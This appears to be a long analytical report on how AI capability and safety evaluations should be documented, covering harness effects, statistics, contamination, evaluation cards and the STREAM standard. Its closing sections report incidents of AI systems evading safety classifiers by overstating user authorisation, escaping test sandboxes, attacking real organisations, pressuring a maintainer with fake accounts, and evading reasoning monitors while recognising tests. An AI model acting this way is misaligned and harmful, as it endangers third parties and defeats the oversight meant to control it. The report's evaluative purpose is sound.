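The test setup affected the score more than reasoning effort did. With no reasoning, the model scored 34 points higher on the adapter than at maximum effort on the standard harness. Every adapter run was also cheaper than every standard run. Effort made a large difference on the standard harness and almost none on the adapter, so the claim that "more reasoning improves the score" would apply to the standard harness but hardly to the adapter. Even on the standard harness it isn't always true, because the model scored lower at low effort than with no reasoning.

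OpenAI had found a likely reason in July, when it investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol played so badly. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

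*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes software that has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with this software. The same model, with the same weights, has therefore scored 13%, 38% and 95% on these games.

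OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the settings that customers get in its products. The Decoder reported that ARC Prize at first replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair. In September, ARC Prize decided to publish both kinds of score, clearly labelled. This seems right, because the standard harness is better for comparing models under equal conditions, while the adapter, which uses the provider's settings, is better for predicting what a customer will see.

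Comparing a score from one setup with a score from the other can mislead people. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens with the 99.9% score but doesn't name the setup there, and many people compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the 7.8% came from the standard harness. When both models are compared on that harness, the score rises from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still an enormous improvement.

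ARC Prize's own summary page, *Results*, has the same weakness. It lists 100.00% for GPT-6.2 and 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in one column without mentioning the setup. A buyer choosing between GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 would see a different model in the lead depending on the setup. The column lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, just behind GPT-6.2. According to a separate review by Mowshowitz, Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard harness, which puts it almost nine points ahead of GPT-6.2.

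### The minimum protocol record

Ten pieces of information are enough to describe most capability tests. If a developer leaves one out, readers can't tell how much it affected the score.

| Item | What to write | How it can move the score |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The exact identifier of the tested weights | An earlier or later version may have had different training |
| Benchmark | Version, subset and number of tasks | Some subsets are easier, and new versions can fix or replace tasks |
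| Prompts | The full text or a link, including any worked examples | Wording and examples change the answers |
| Scaffold and tools | Software and version; memory, code, search and blocked websites | The model may remember more, calculate reliably or look things up |
| Reasoning and token budget | Effort setting, token limit, and any limit on time or cost | A tight limit can cut the model off before it answers |
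| Sampling settings | Temperature and similar settings, or "provider's default" | More randomness can help across many attempts and hurt a single one |
| Attempts | Number per task, and how they became one score | The best of five attempts scores higher than the average of five |
| Grader | Program, people or model, with version and marking rule | A lenient grader accepts answers that a strict one rejects |
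| Exclusions | How many tasks or attempts the tester dropped, and why | Dropping failures raises the average |
| Release status | Whether customers get this version with these safeguards | Safeguards can block some tasks and lower the score |

A model's score can depend on which subset of a test is used, even when every other condition stays the same. On the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on ARC-AGI-3's public games and 7.8% on the "semi-private" ones, which ARC Prize doesn't publish. A developer that named only "ARC-AGI-3", without the subset, could report the higher score without saying anything false.

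The choice of prompt can reverse a test's conclusion. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, tested one of Alibaba's Qwen models for stereotypes about Christian and Muslim men and women. They used 5% as the rate of stereotyped wording that a typical audit would flag. The rate exceeded 5% for all four groups when they asked the model to continue a story, but stayed below 5% for all four when they asked for a human resources memo. An auditor who tried only one kind of prompt could honestly reach either conclusion, so developers should test several kinds and report the results for each.

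Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token. Higher values make less probable tokens more likely to be picked, so repeated attempts vary more. Some services don't let outsiders set the temperature, in which case the tester should record that they used the default.

Results from repeated attempts are easy to misreport, because "accuracy" can refer to several calculations. Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time. Its average over five attempts will be about 30%, but the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Developers can legitimately average the attempts, take the most common answer, or count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, as long as they name the method.

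More attempts also require more compute. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports o3's results on 100 semi-private tasks from an earlier benchmark, ARC-AGI-1. The score rose from 75.7% with 6 samples per task to 87.5% with 1,024, which used 172 times as much compute. A customer who pays for one answer won't get the accuracy measured with 1,024 samples.

Selective repetition is harder to spot. When GPT-5.6 Sol scored below 80 on a game, Zeng and colleagues reran the game at a higher effort setting and kept the better result. This rule can never lower the total score, and some of the gain is luck. They state the rule, so readers can discount the score accordingly.

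Excluding tasks can also raise a score. If a model solves 120 of 200 tasks and the test software crashes on 16 others, its score is 60% with the crashes counted as failures and 65.2% without them. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* counts unfinished tasks as wrong, which is strict but clear. Refusals need a rule too. Vladimirova and colleagues warn that many fairness audits discard them without saying so. An auditor who does this could miss that a model helps one group and refuses to help another.

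The last row is about customers, who use the model with its safeguards on. Fable 5.1's stricter safeguards, for example, probably lowered its Terminal-Bench score by five points. A developer can reasonably test without safeguards to measure what the weights can do, but it should then also report the score for the product it sells.

A full record takes up a page, but the label beside the score can be much shorter. For GPT-6 Astra, it might have read:

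GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games using ARC Prize's Provider Adapter at high effort. Its best score on the standard harness was 62.7%, at maximum effort. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the standard harness.

### How much of a score is chance

Suppose a model answers 124 of 200 questions correctly, or 62%. With another 200 questions of the same kind, it would probably get a slightly different score. The standard error estimates the typical size of that variation:

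SE = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200) = 0.034

Here *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* is the number of questions. The standard error is 3.4 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way, from 55% to 69%.

Now suppose a rival scores 66% on a test of the same size. Its standard error is about the same, and the standard error of the difference combines the two:

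SE of the difference = √(3.43² + 3.35²) = 4.8 points

The rival leads by 4 points, with a 95% interval from 5 points behind to 13 points ahead. This means 200 questions are too few to tell whether the rival is better, worse or equal. With these scores, each model would have to answer about 1,100 questions before the 95% interval for a 4-point lead excluded zero.

This formula assumes that the questions are independent, but they often come in groups. If the 200 questions consist of 40 passages with five questions each, a model that misunderstands one passage may get all five wrong. The standard error then grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where *m* is the number of questions in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). With *m* = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 1.73 and the standard error rises from 3.4 to 5.9 points. ARC-AGI-3 also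 has grouped results, because working out one level of a game helps a model with the next. A tester should therefore calculate the score's uncertainty from the number of games, not the number of levels.

Repeating a test improves the precision of its score less than people expect, because it reduces only the randomness in the model's answers. Reducing the error that comes from the choice of questions requires more questions. Suppose a model answers the same 200 questions five times and averages 62%. Applying the simple formula to all 1,000 answers gives a standard error of 1.5 points, which is too small because there are still only 200 questions. The right method is to average the five marks for each question, then calculate the standard error from those 200 averages. If a third of the variance in single-run marks came from the model changing its answers between runs, the result would be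 about 2.9 points.

The same reasoning applies to Mythos 5.1's 91.33% on ArXivMath, from four attempts at each of 49 problems. Its standard error lies between 2 points, if the attempts were effectively independent, and 4 points, if the model always succeeded or always failed on a given problem. Mythos scored 4.6 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if the attempts were effectively independent and GPT-5.6 Sol also had four per problem, the standard error of that difference is about 3.1 points, so the two scores alone don't establish a lead.

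A paired comparison can settle some of these cases without any new questions. When both models answer the same 200 questions, the ones they both get right or both get wrong say nothing about which is better, so only the disagreements matter. The rival's 4-point lead means it answered 132 correctly against 124. These are two ways that could happen:

| | Only the rival was right | Only the first model was right | SE of the difference |
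|---|---|---|---|
| Few disagreements | 10 | 2 | 1.7 points |
| Many disagreements | 40 | 32 | 4.2 points |

Two models could score 62% and 66% on the same test in different ways. If the higher-scoring model correctly answered 10 questions that the other missed, and missed 2 that the other answered correctly, its lead is more than twice the standard error. An exact test shows that equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven 4% of the time. If those counts were 40 and 32, the scores would be the same, but the lead would be smaller than its standard error. To run this check, readers need both models' marks for each question. Developers can release those marks under question numbers and keep the questions themselves secret.

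Long tables of benchmarks also call for some caution. If a developer compared two models that were equally good at everything on 40 tests, about two of the differences would be statistically significant at the usual 95% level by chance. A standard error also covers only random variation in the questions and answers, so it would not have reflected the 30-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's two setups.

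### Reporting train-test overlap

Only the developer can search all the training data for test questions, so outsiders depend on its report. That report needs to include the search method, the threshold for counting a question as affected, the share of questions affected, and the score with and without those questions.

Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions. The developer searches its training data for any run of 13 words that also appears in a question, and flags the question if such runs cover at least half of it. It flags 60 questions, or 12%.

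| | Questions | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 500 | 360 | 72.0% |
| Flagged | 60 | 54 | 90.0% |
| Not flagged | 440 | 306 | 69.5% |

The developer should publish all three rows. Leaving out the flagged questions lowers the score by 2.5 points, but memorisation may not explain the whole drop. Famous questions get copied more often and may also be easier, so the model might have done well on them anyway. To check, the developer can write new versions of the flagged questions with different names and numbers. If the model's score on them falls well below 90%, it was probably recalling some of the answers.

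The opposite error is more worrying. A search for identical wording misses translations and paraphrases. For example, the abstracts behind ArXivMath's problems can state the results in quite different words from the questions, so a 13-word search might find nothing even if the training data included every abstract. Here the developer should search for the papers themselves, which is simple when each problem has a known source.

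The developer should also explain its choice of threshold. If it flagged only questions that appeared in full, it might find 10 instead of 60 and report an overlap of 2%. Reporting results at two thresholds takes one extra line and shows whether the choice matters. The developer should separate questions that appeared with their answers from those that appeared alone, since the first kind is more harmful.

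The search for test questions or similar tasks in the training data has to cover every training stage, not only pretraining. A contractor may have written similar tasks for reinforcement learning, or another model may have reproduced test questions in synthetic data. Searching the web during a test is a separate problem and belongs under tools, with the list of websites that the tester blocked.

Some benchmarks avoid most contamination by using questions written after the model's training data ends. The developer then needs to give the date the questions were written and the date the training data ends. If the developer hasn't searched the training data for the test questions, it should say so, as Anthropic did for ArXivMath.

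### What public test results leave out

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) measured how often public results come with this kind of information. To determine what should accompany a score, they first selected 52 of 748 candidate papers on testing AI and extracted 730 recommendations from them. They also interviewed 12 practitioners (10, according to another passage in the paper), including people who run tests at companies and government agencies, and a policy assistant in Europe.

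They then built a tool that combines three sources: a shared database of test results called Every Eval Ever, benchmark descriptions that a language model drafted from the benchmarks' papers and web pages, and basic facts about each model. In June 2026 the collection covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. In most of the analysis, an entry is one model's result on one benchmark, measured by one metric.

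| Measure | Finding |
|---|---|
| Entries missing at least one basic reproducibility field | 96.5% of 50,461 |
| Entries with no token limit | 95.6% |
| Entries with no temperature | 93.9% |
| Entries for agent benchmarks with no plan or limits for the test | 100% |
| Median completeness of a benchmark's documentation | 10.7% |
| Reproducibility fields filled in when a developer and an outsider reported on the same model and benchmark (180 cases) | 0.0% by developers, 16.6% by outsiders |
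| Combinations of model and benchmark that only one party reported | 98.2% of 49,865 |
| Results from several organisations that differed by more than the 5% threshold | 51.9% of 181 |

Where a comparison was possible, developers supplied none of the basic settings, and outsiders supplied few. Self-reported results went unchecked most often on agent benchmarks, where developers were the only source for 15.1% of results, compared with 12.5% on general benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. Agent results most need a second tester because the scores depend heavily on the scaffold, as ARC-AGI-3 shows.

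Reported scores for the same model on the same test can differ widely. Three organisations reported GPT-5's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and their figures ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. The lowest figure implies that GPT-5 failed about one problem in seven, and the highest about one in ninety.

The study's overall finding is believable, but several of its exact percentages need to be read with care. The 96.5% covers only what was entered in the database. A developer may have given a token limit in a footnote that nobody copied over, which can easily happen when results are scraped from leaderboards. Anthropic, for example, does give a token limit for Humanity's Last Exam, so the 0.0% for developers could partly reflect such omissions. An empty temperature field may also just mean that the provider doesn't let anyone set the temperature.

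The same measure is also too generous. For an ordinary benchmark, the only basic fields are the temperature and the token limit. A result passes if it includes both, even if nobody recorded the prompts or the number of attempts, so the 3.5% of entries that pass are not necessarily reproducible.

The median of 10.7%, or 3 of the 28 fields in the researchers' scheme, is the most misleading figure. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one of the drafted descriptions, so the median falls among the 424 that didn't. It mostly reflects the fact that the tool hadn't yet covered those benchmarks, some of which may have excellent papers behind them. Benchmarks with descriptions score much higher. MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test, has 26 of the 28 fields, and the 64 benchmarks for GPT-5 with descriptions score 93%, against 11% for the rest.

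The 51.9% comes from only 181 groups of results. By a broader count, the gap exceeded the threshold for 7.2% of the model and benchmark combinations that several parties reported. The threshold also doesn't account for chance. On a contest with 30 problems, two extra correct answers raise the score by 6.7 points, which the tool would flag as a disagreement.

Some scores may appear to disagree only because they belong to different models. On MMLU-Pro, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in sizes from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, so the two organisations may well have tested different models. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their software can confuse benchmarks with ambiguous names, and model names cause the same problem. Naming the exact checkpoint in each record would prevent most of this confusion.

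None of the measures assesses the quality of a test. A developer could document a poor test fully and still get a perfect completeness score, and the researchers worry that companies will treat such scores as evidence that the test was good. Train-test overlap doesn't count towards completeness because it appears only in free-text comments. The researchers plan to give it its own fields, and they should probably do that before refining the percentages further.

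### Short formats and the problem of unused forms

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), a separate proposal despite the similar name, reviews 68 papers and sorts the complaints into three groups: results that others can't reproduce, reports that people can't find or understand, and claims that nobody is accountable for. It proposes a single table per model that is "easy to write", "easy to read" and "easy to find". The table lists the input and output types, the languages tested, each benchmark with its metric and style of prompting, safety results, outside assessments and footnotes. The paper also calls for a clear way for outsiders to challenge a claim, which most other formats lack.

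The example card for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model shows a score of 85.1 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with eight worked examples in the prompt. A reader can take that in within seconds. In the example card for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, six of the eleven capability results have no metric, and the rows for safety tests and outside assessments are empty. The card makes these omissions easy to see, whereas readers could miss them in a long report.

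The Qwen3 card also seems to name the wrong checkpoint. The title lists Qwen3-4B-Base, the pretrained version, but such a model would be unlikely to score 81.2% on a strict test of following instructions. The results probably belong to the post-trained version, so anyone who downloaded the base model because of this card would likely find that it follows instructions less well than the score suggests.

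An EvalCard works well as a cover page, but it leaves out too much to be the whole description. Unlike the ten-item record, it has no fields for the token budget, the number of attempts, the grader, exclusions, uncertainty or train-test overlap. A card for GPT-6.2 Astra could list 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and mention the adapter only if someone added a footnote.

Vladimirova and colleagues propose Fairness Cards, which are narrower but closer to a real protocol. The cards record the kinds of prompt, sampling settings, number of samples per prompt, uncertainty intervals, scoring method and treatment of refusals. They cover bias, but all of these items would suit a capability test. STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, is similarly specialised. Evaluation Cards has the widest scope and, unlike the others, compiles already published information instead of relying on developers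 to write a new document.

A reasonable objection to long forms is that nobody will fill them in or read them, and there is evidence for both. Reuel and colleagues note that documentation of this kind has not caught on widely. Their own collection includes a voluntary field for whether a model or benchmark is still in use, and it was empty for every benchmark. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, gathered 22 model and system cards totalling about 476,000 words, which would take 32 hours to read at 250 words a minute. They responded by trying to fit the most useful facts about a model onto something the size of a Pokémon card.

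Documenting a test takes fairly little writing, because the test software already has most of the record. Running a test requires the model's identifier, the prompts, the temperature, the token limit and the number of attempts, so the software can export them with the score. People have to write only the parts that need judgement, mainly the reasons for exclusions, the search for overlap and the release status.

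Most settings also stay the same from one benchmark to the next, so a developer can state its defaults once and then list the exceptions. Listing ten items for each of 40 benchmarks would take 400 entries. If only two items per benchmark differ from the defaults, the developer needs 90 entries (ten defaults and 80 exceptions), which would add two or three pages to a 200-page system card.

A short label beside each score can give the setup and the margin of error, with a link to the full record for readers who need it. The Evaluation Cards site similarly shows the same data in a plain-language summary and a detailed research view. When the prompt is missing, the summary reads "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented", which a policymaker can understand without knowing what a prompt template is.

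A detailed record can also be worth publishing for just a few readers. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, printed the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8%. Few of its readers would have opened ARC Prize's table of effort levels and costs, but Constantin did, and she used it to correct the story within days.

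## Describing safety tests and the decisions based on them

In spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 59% on SecureBio's virology test, the same as the older o1. Both models had to pick one correct answer from a list. SecureBio later ran the harder version it recommends, which requires finding every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that scores in the easier format may have hit a ceiling. OpenAI had named the format in its report, but readers couldn't tell that the format mattered or whether a score of 59% was cause for concern.

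A safety score has to support a decision about release, while a capability score mostly helps people compare models. The developer therefore needs to add to the general protocol record by explaining which harm the safety test is about, what result would raise or rule out concern, which safeguards were on, how hard the testers tried, how people do on the same test, and what the developer did because of the result. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, advice from Canada's innovation department (ISED), likewise begins with the purpose of the test and the setting it is meant to inform.

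### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed checklist for such descriptions. STREAM stands for "a Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". The three lead authors separately extended an earlier checklist, merged their drafts, and asked 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and leading AI companies for comments. Five people then tried a near-final version on two real reports, and the team clarified the wording in response. Version 1 still seems to be the latest.

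| Group | Criteria | What the developer should report | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The capability and the harm it could lead to; scores that would raise or rule out concern; an example question and answer | Readers can judge whether the test measures anything dangerous |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | Number and type of questions; who wrote and checked the answer key; who or what graded, and how far graders agreed | Wrong keys, ambiguous questions and lenient graders all distort a score |
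| Elicitation | 3 | Model version; active safeguards; prompts, tools and effort | A half-hearted test can make a dangerous model look harmless |
| Performance | 3 | Average or best result; uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions | One dangerous answer can matter more than a harmless average |
| Baseline | 5 | Number, qualifications and results of the people who took the test, or the reason for having none and another comparison | A score on its own means little |
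| Interpretation | 5 | Conclusion; evidence that would have changed it; near-term forecast; time allowed for interpreting results; disagreements | Readers can see whether the tests could have affected the decision |

Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a fuller one. A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum, a whole point for meeting both, and nothing otherwise. For safeguards, the minimum is to state which ones were active and whether the testers tried to bypass them. Full credit also requires a measure of how hard they tried, such as the hours spent.

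No single test has to meet all 28 criteria. For a multiple-choice test with a human comparison, the six criteria about graders and the two about explaining the absence of a human comparison don't apply, which leaves 20. A report that met six of these fully and five partly would earn 8.5 points out of 20. Such totals can mislead because every criterion counts equally. A report earns as much for stating the number of questions as for stating what evidence would have changed the conclusion, though the second is far more useful to a regulator.

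The standard covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities, though McCaslin and colleagues expect it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity or AI research. It applies to each document separately, so a developer gets no credit for a human comparison that appears only in the benchmark's original paper. Developers can keep dangerous details out of the report if an independent body has seen them and attests to what they show.

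STREAM grades how a test is reported, not the test itself, so McCaslin and colleagues warn against using a grade to judge whether a model is safe.

### The result that would change the conclusion

A test can inform a decision only if some possible result would change that decision. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which a developer registers a threshold with an outside body before running a test of laboratory troubleshooting. A score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill. The questions are multiple-choice and easier than real laboratory work, so a model that fails them would probably be a poor laboratory assistant. A score above 60% would show much less, and the developer would have to test further.

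Anthropic ended up in that second position with Mythos 5.1. In a simulation of covert influence campaigns, a version without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated, meaning it could no longer separate strong models from stronger ones, and because the targets were simulated people. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting both the score and its doubts, but it must have known before the test that the targets were simulated. If a high score proves nothing, the test can only provide reassurance, so a developer that gets a high score should name the further test that would settle the question.

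Developers can also change their thresholds. Mowshowitz noticed in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic had changed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons from whether a model could significantly help people trying to make one to whether it could replace scarce human experts, which is harder to reach. Anthropic called the change a revision in its policy but a clarification in the system card. Anyone who compared "below the threshold" in two successive cards could have been comparing results against different thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists its updated thresholds for novel weapons and for AI research under changes to its policy. A developer should also mention such a change next to the result it affects.

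Many older tests no longer rule out dangerous capabilities, because models pass them. Mowshowitz objects in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's tests of autonomy are saturated, so the decision rests on the company's judgement. There may be no good alternative to judgement for now, but a developer can still explain what would change its mind. Reed and colleagues propose that developers publish in advance a set of results that would indicate much higher risk than expected, without promising to be bound by them.

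Anthropic gives some of its reasoning in its biological assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026. It concludes that the model could help someone make a known weapon but not a novel one, partly because the model "did not improve on several of the weaknesses" that had kept Mythos 5.1 out of the higher category. Readers can look for those weaknesses in the next model's card, but the word "several" doesn't make clear whether Opus 5.5 had overcome the others.

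### Safeguards, refusals and effort

Testing a model without its safeguards indicates what help someone might get from it by defeating the safeguards or stealing the model. But removing safeguards doesn't always raise the score. McCaslin and colleagues point out that on two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests, the version of o1 with safeguards outscored the version without them, possibly because the training that removes refusals had also damaged the model's abilities.

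Even a careful card can contradict itself about a model's safeguards. In the summary of its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes Mythos as having "more permissive safeguards" in areas such as biology. Ten pages later, it writes that Mythos "has no safeguards" and therefore reflects the model's underlying capabilities. If some safeguards were still on, a low score might partly reflect refusals.

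Refusals can distort a score in either direction, depending on how the tester counts them. Suppose a model refuses 90 out of 100 questions and gets eight of the other ten right. Its raw score is 8%, and its score on the questions it answered is 80%. Neither score is a good estimate of what the model knows, since the questions it refused may have been harder or more dangerous. SecureBio corrected for refusals when it assessed a pre-release checkpoint on several biology tests. It also reported that the only two models with higher corrected scores than the checkpoint on two of the tests had refused between 35% and 90% of the questions. Because SecureBio disclosed that range, readers know to treat those models' scores cautiously.

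Testing effort is harder to describe than safeguards, but a few numbers help a lot. Anthropic writes that it has found no evidence of a "critical-severity jailbreak" for Opus 5.5, meaning a prompt or method that defeats the safeguards in the most serious way. That finding would be much stronger evidence after 1,000 hours of expert attack than after ten, so a developer should report the hours alongside it. A developer that uses a phrase like "custom fine-tuning" should likewise describe the data and method it used to improve the model's performance on the test.

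### Human comparisons and the published grades

Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores on biology and chemistry tests with those of earlier Gemini models, so readers could see only that it was somewhat better than the previous one. Reed and colleagues reached a much more serious finding by comparing the same scores with published scores from human experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly level with them on the other three.

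The comparison still needed a caveat because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, in which they had to select every correct answer, while Gemini had to pick only one. Developers should report differences like this, along with how many people took the test, what qualified them as experts, how they were recruited and what motivated them to do well. Without these details, "expert level" could mean anything from a few graduate students to 15 specialists with decades of experience.

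Reed and colleagues also published STREAM grades for three reports from spring 2025. Two of the three graders usually graded each test separately, then all three settled disagreements together, occasionally by majority vote. They sent the grades to the companies for comment before finalising them.

| Report | Criteria met at least partly |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 on one test, 8 of 22 on another |
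| Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 on any test |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 on any test |

Only Google gave labelled confidence intervals for the virology test, but it left out the human scores that OpenAI and Anthropic gave. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were partly met by at least one report, so developers could improve a lot just by copying each other. No report included an example question, a full account of elicitation or a concrete statement of what would have disproved its conclusions.

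These grades are more than a year old, so they are a poor guide to current cards. All three graders also helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could grade some items differently. They chose reports that were already among the most detailed, so the rest of the industry was probably worse. Anyone who reuses the grades should identify the criteria by description rather than by number, because the paper gives three different numbers for the one about example questions.

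### One result from the Claude Opus 5.5 card

The Opus 5.5 card includes an outside evaluation by METR of whether the model could greatly speed up AI research. METR also published the evaluation separately (METR, 2026). STREAM wasn't written for evaluations of this kind, but most of its questions apply to them.

Many people read only the summary of a long card, so the marks below cover the short statement of the finding, meaning Anthropic's summary paragraph and METR's opening account of its terms, aims and access. They aren't a grade for the whole card, and its detailed sections may include items marked absent here. "Partial" means that the statement gives some of the information STREAM calls for, which is more lenient than the standard's own rule.

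| Item | What the short statement gives | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Whether AI dramatically accelerates AI research at Anthropic | Present |
| Possible harm | No explanation of why faster AI research would be dangerous | Absent |
| Result that would change the conclusion | Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI; no equivalent for METR's tasks | Partial |
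| Size of the test | Five tasks | Present |
| Version and safeguards | The model's name, but no checkpoint or list of safeguards | Partial |
| Elicitation | Ten business days of access through an API (a connection for software), but no tools, budget or working hours | Partial |
| Scores and uncertainty | "At or slightly above" Mythos 5.1, with no figures | Absent |
| Human comparison | "Far from substituting" for Anthropic's researchers and engineers, with no measured human result | Partial |
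| Overall conclusion | No sustained doubling, and well short of replacing staff | Present |
| Time to interpret results; disagreements | Neither | Absent |
| Effect on release | None stated for AI research | Absent |

The weakest point is the difference between how Anthropic and METR describe the external testing. Anthropic writes that it produced findings "consistent with" its determination. METR writes that its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold" in Anthropic's policies. Both statements can be true, but a reader who saw only Anthropic's might think METR had confirmed that the model was below the threshold.

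METR set out to assess whether using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. Testing a model through an API can help answer the first question. The second concerns what happened inside Anthropic, so an outside tester depends on information from the company. The description of the assessment should state what the company provided.

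The biological finding in the same summary is easier to connect to a decision. Anthropic places Opus 5.5 in its lower category of biological capability and says it is therefore releasing the model with the same expanded safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

### Outside evaluations, red-teaming and uplift studies

METR is unusually open about its independence. It worked under an unpaid agreement and drafted the summary itself. Anthropic could then review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version. Every outside evaluation should come with a note covering these terms, as well as whether the tester can publish without the developer's permission and whether it can publish a disagreement. An unpaid tester still has some reason to be tactful, because it needs the company's cooperation to test the next model.

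Access and time affect how much an outside test can find. Anthropic gives outside testers versions of a model with harmlessness training, without it, or both, and says their input contributes to its launch decisions. For each test, readers need to know which version the testers had, whether they had access to its visible reasoning, and whether they finished before the company decided. Results that arrive on the day of the launch can't have much influence on the decision.

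For red-teaming, the developer should describe the attackers' expertise, how many hours they worked, how many attempts they made and what counted as success. It should report the worst successful attack as well as the average result, since attackers will share a method that works. If the developer fixed a weakness, it should report whether the same attackers tried again after the fix.

A human uplift study measures how much a model helps people compared with the tools they already have, such as a search engine. Researchers often assign people at random to work with or without the model. The report should give the participants' background, the tools and time each group had, any training in using the model, and how many participants dropped out. It should also state whether the researchers defined success in advance.

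Uplift studies are expensive and therefore often small. If 12 of 20 people succeed with a model's help and eight of 20 succeed without it, the difference is 20 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −10 to +50. The developer could correctly report "no significant uplift", but should also publish the interval because the result is compatible with a very large uplift.

Behavioural alignment tests check for misconduct that nobody requested, such as deceiving a user or exceeding permissions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model got the best scores so far on the company's automated audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic had also broadened its testing to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. A developer that adds scenarios like these should also test older models on them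 so that the scores are comparable.

The developer also needs to explain who or what played the users and judged the behaviour, and which kinds of misconduct the test could miss. Evidence from actual use is a valuable check on the test results. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found cases where the model got round safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what a user had authorised. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses, but readers need to know the total number of monitored responses to interpret that share.

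### The UK test of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. It had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in ten of those runs. In the most serious case, which AISI (2026) described in an October follow-up, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted.

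AISI had given the models open internet access and switched off some safety filters to find out whether they could be misused for cyberattacks. Without those two facts, the result is easy to misread. Ten out of 122 is about 8%, but customers should not expect attacks at that rate because they normally have the filters. The runs also involved several models, so a reader would need the number of runs for each one to work out the rate for Mythos 5.

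Internet access also changes what a test can detect. In a closed environment, the same model might have attacked only simulated people, or had no one to attack. It might also have scored lower on the challenge because it couldn't look anything up. So the record should include which sites and services the model could reach, which filters were off and who was monitoring the test.

The description of a test should also distinguish the access that testers intended the model to have from the access it actually had. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* recounts how OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment through an unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI might honestly have described that test beforehand as having no internet access, but the description would have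 been wrong. After the incident, Anthropic reviewed its own records and found three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet during a test and broken into an organisation's systems.

AISI's report on its later test, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), states at the start that a language model simulated the whole scenario, so nothing GPT-6 Astra did could affect the real world. It also explains that the cyber classifiers were off because AISI wanted to measure what GPT-6 Astra would attempt if nothing stopped it. GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did, and readers can tell that this finding is about the model's tendencies, not how well OpenAI's product blocks attacks.

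### Signs that a model knew it was in a test

Simulation makes testing safer, but the model may notice that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI was right to include both findings, because they weaken the favourable results elsewhere in the card.

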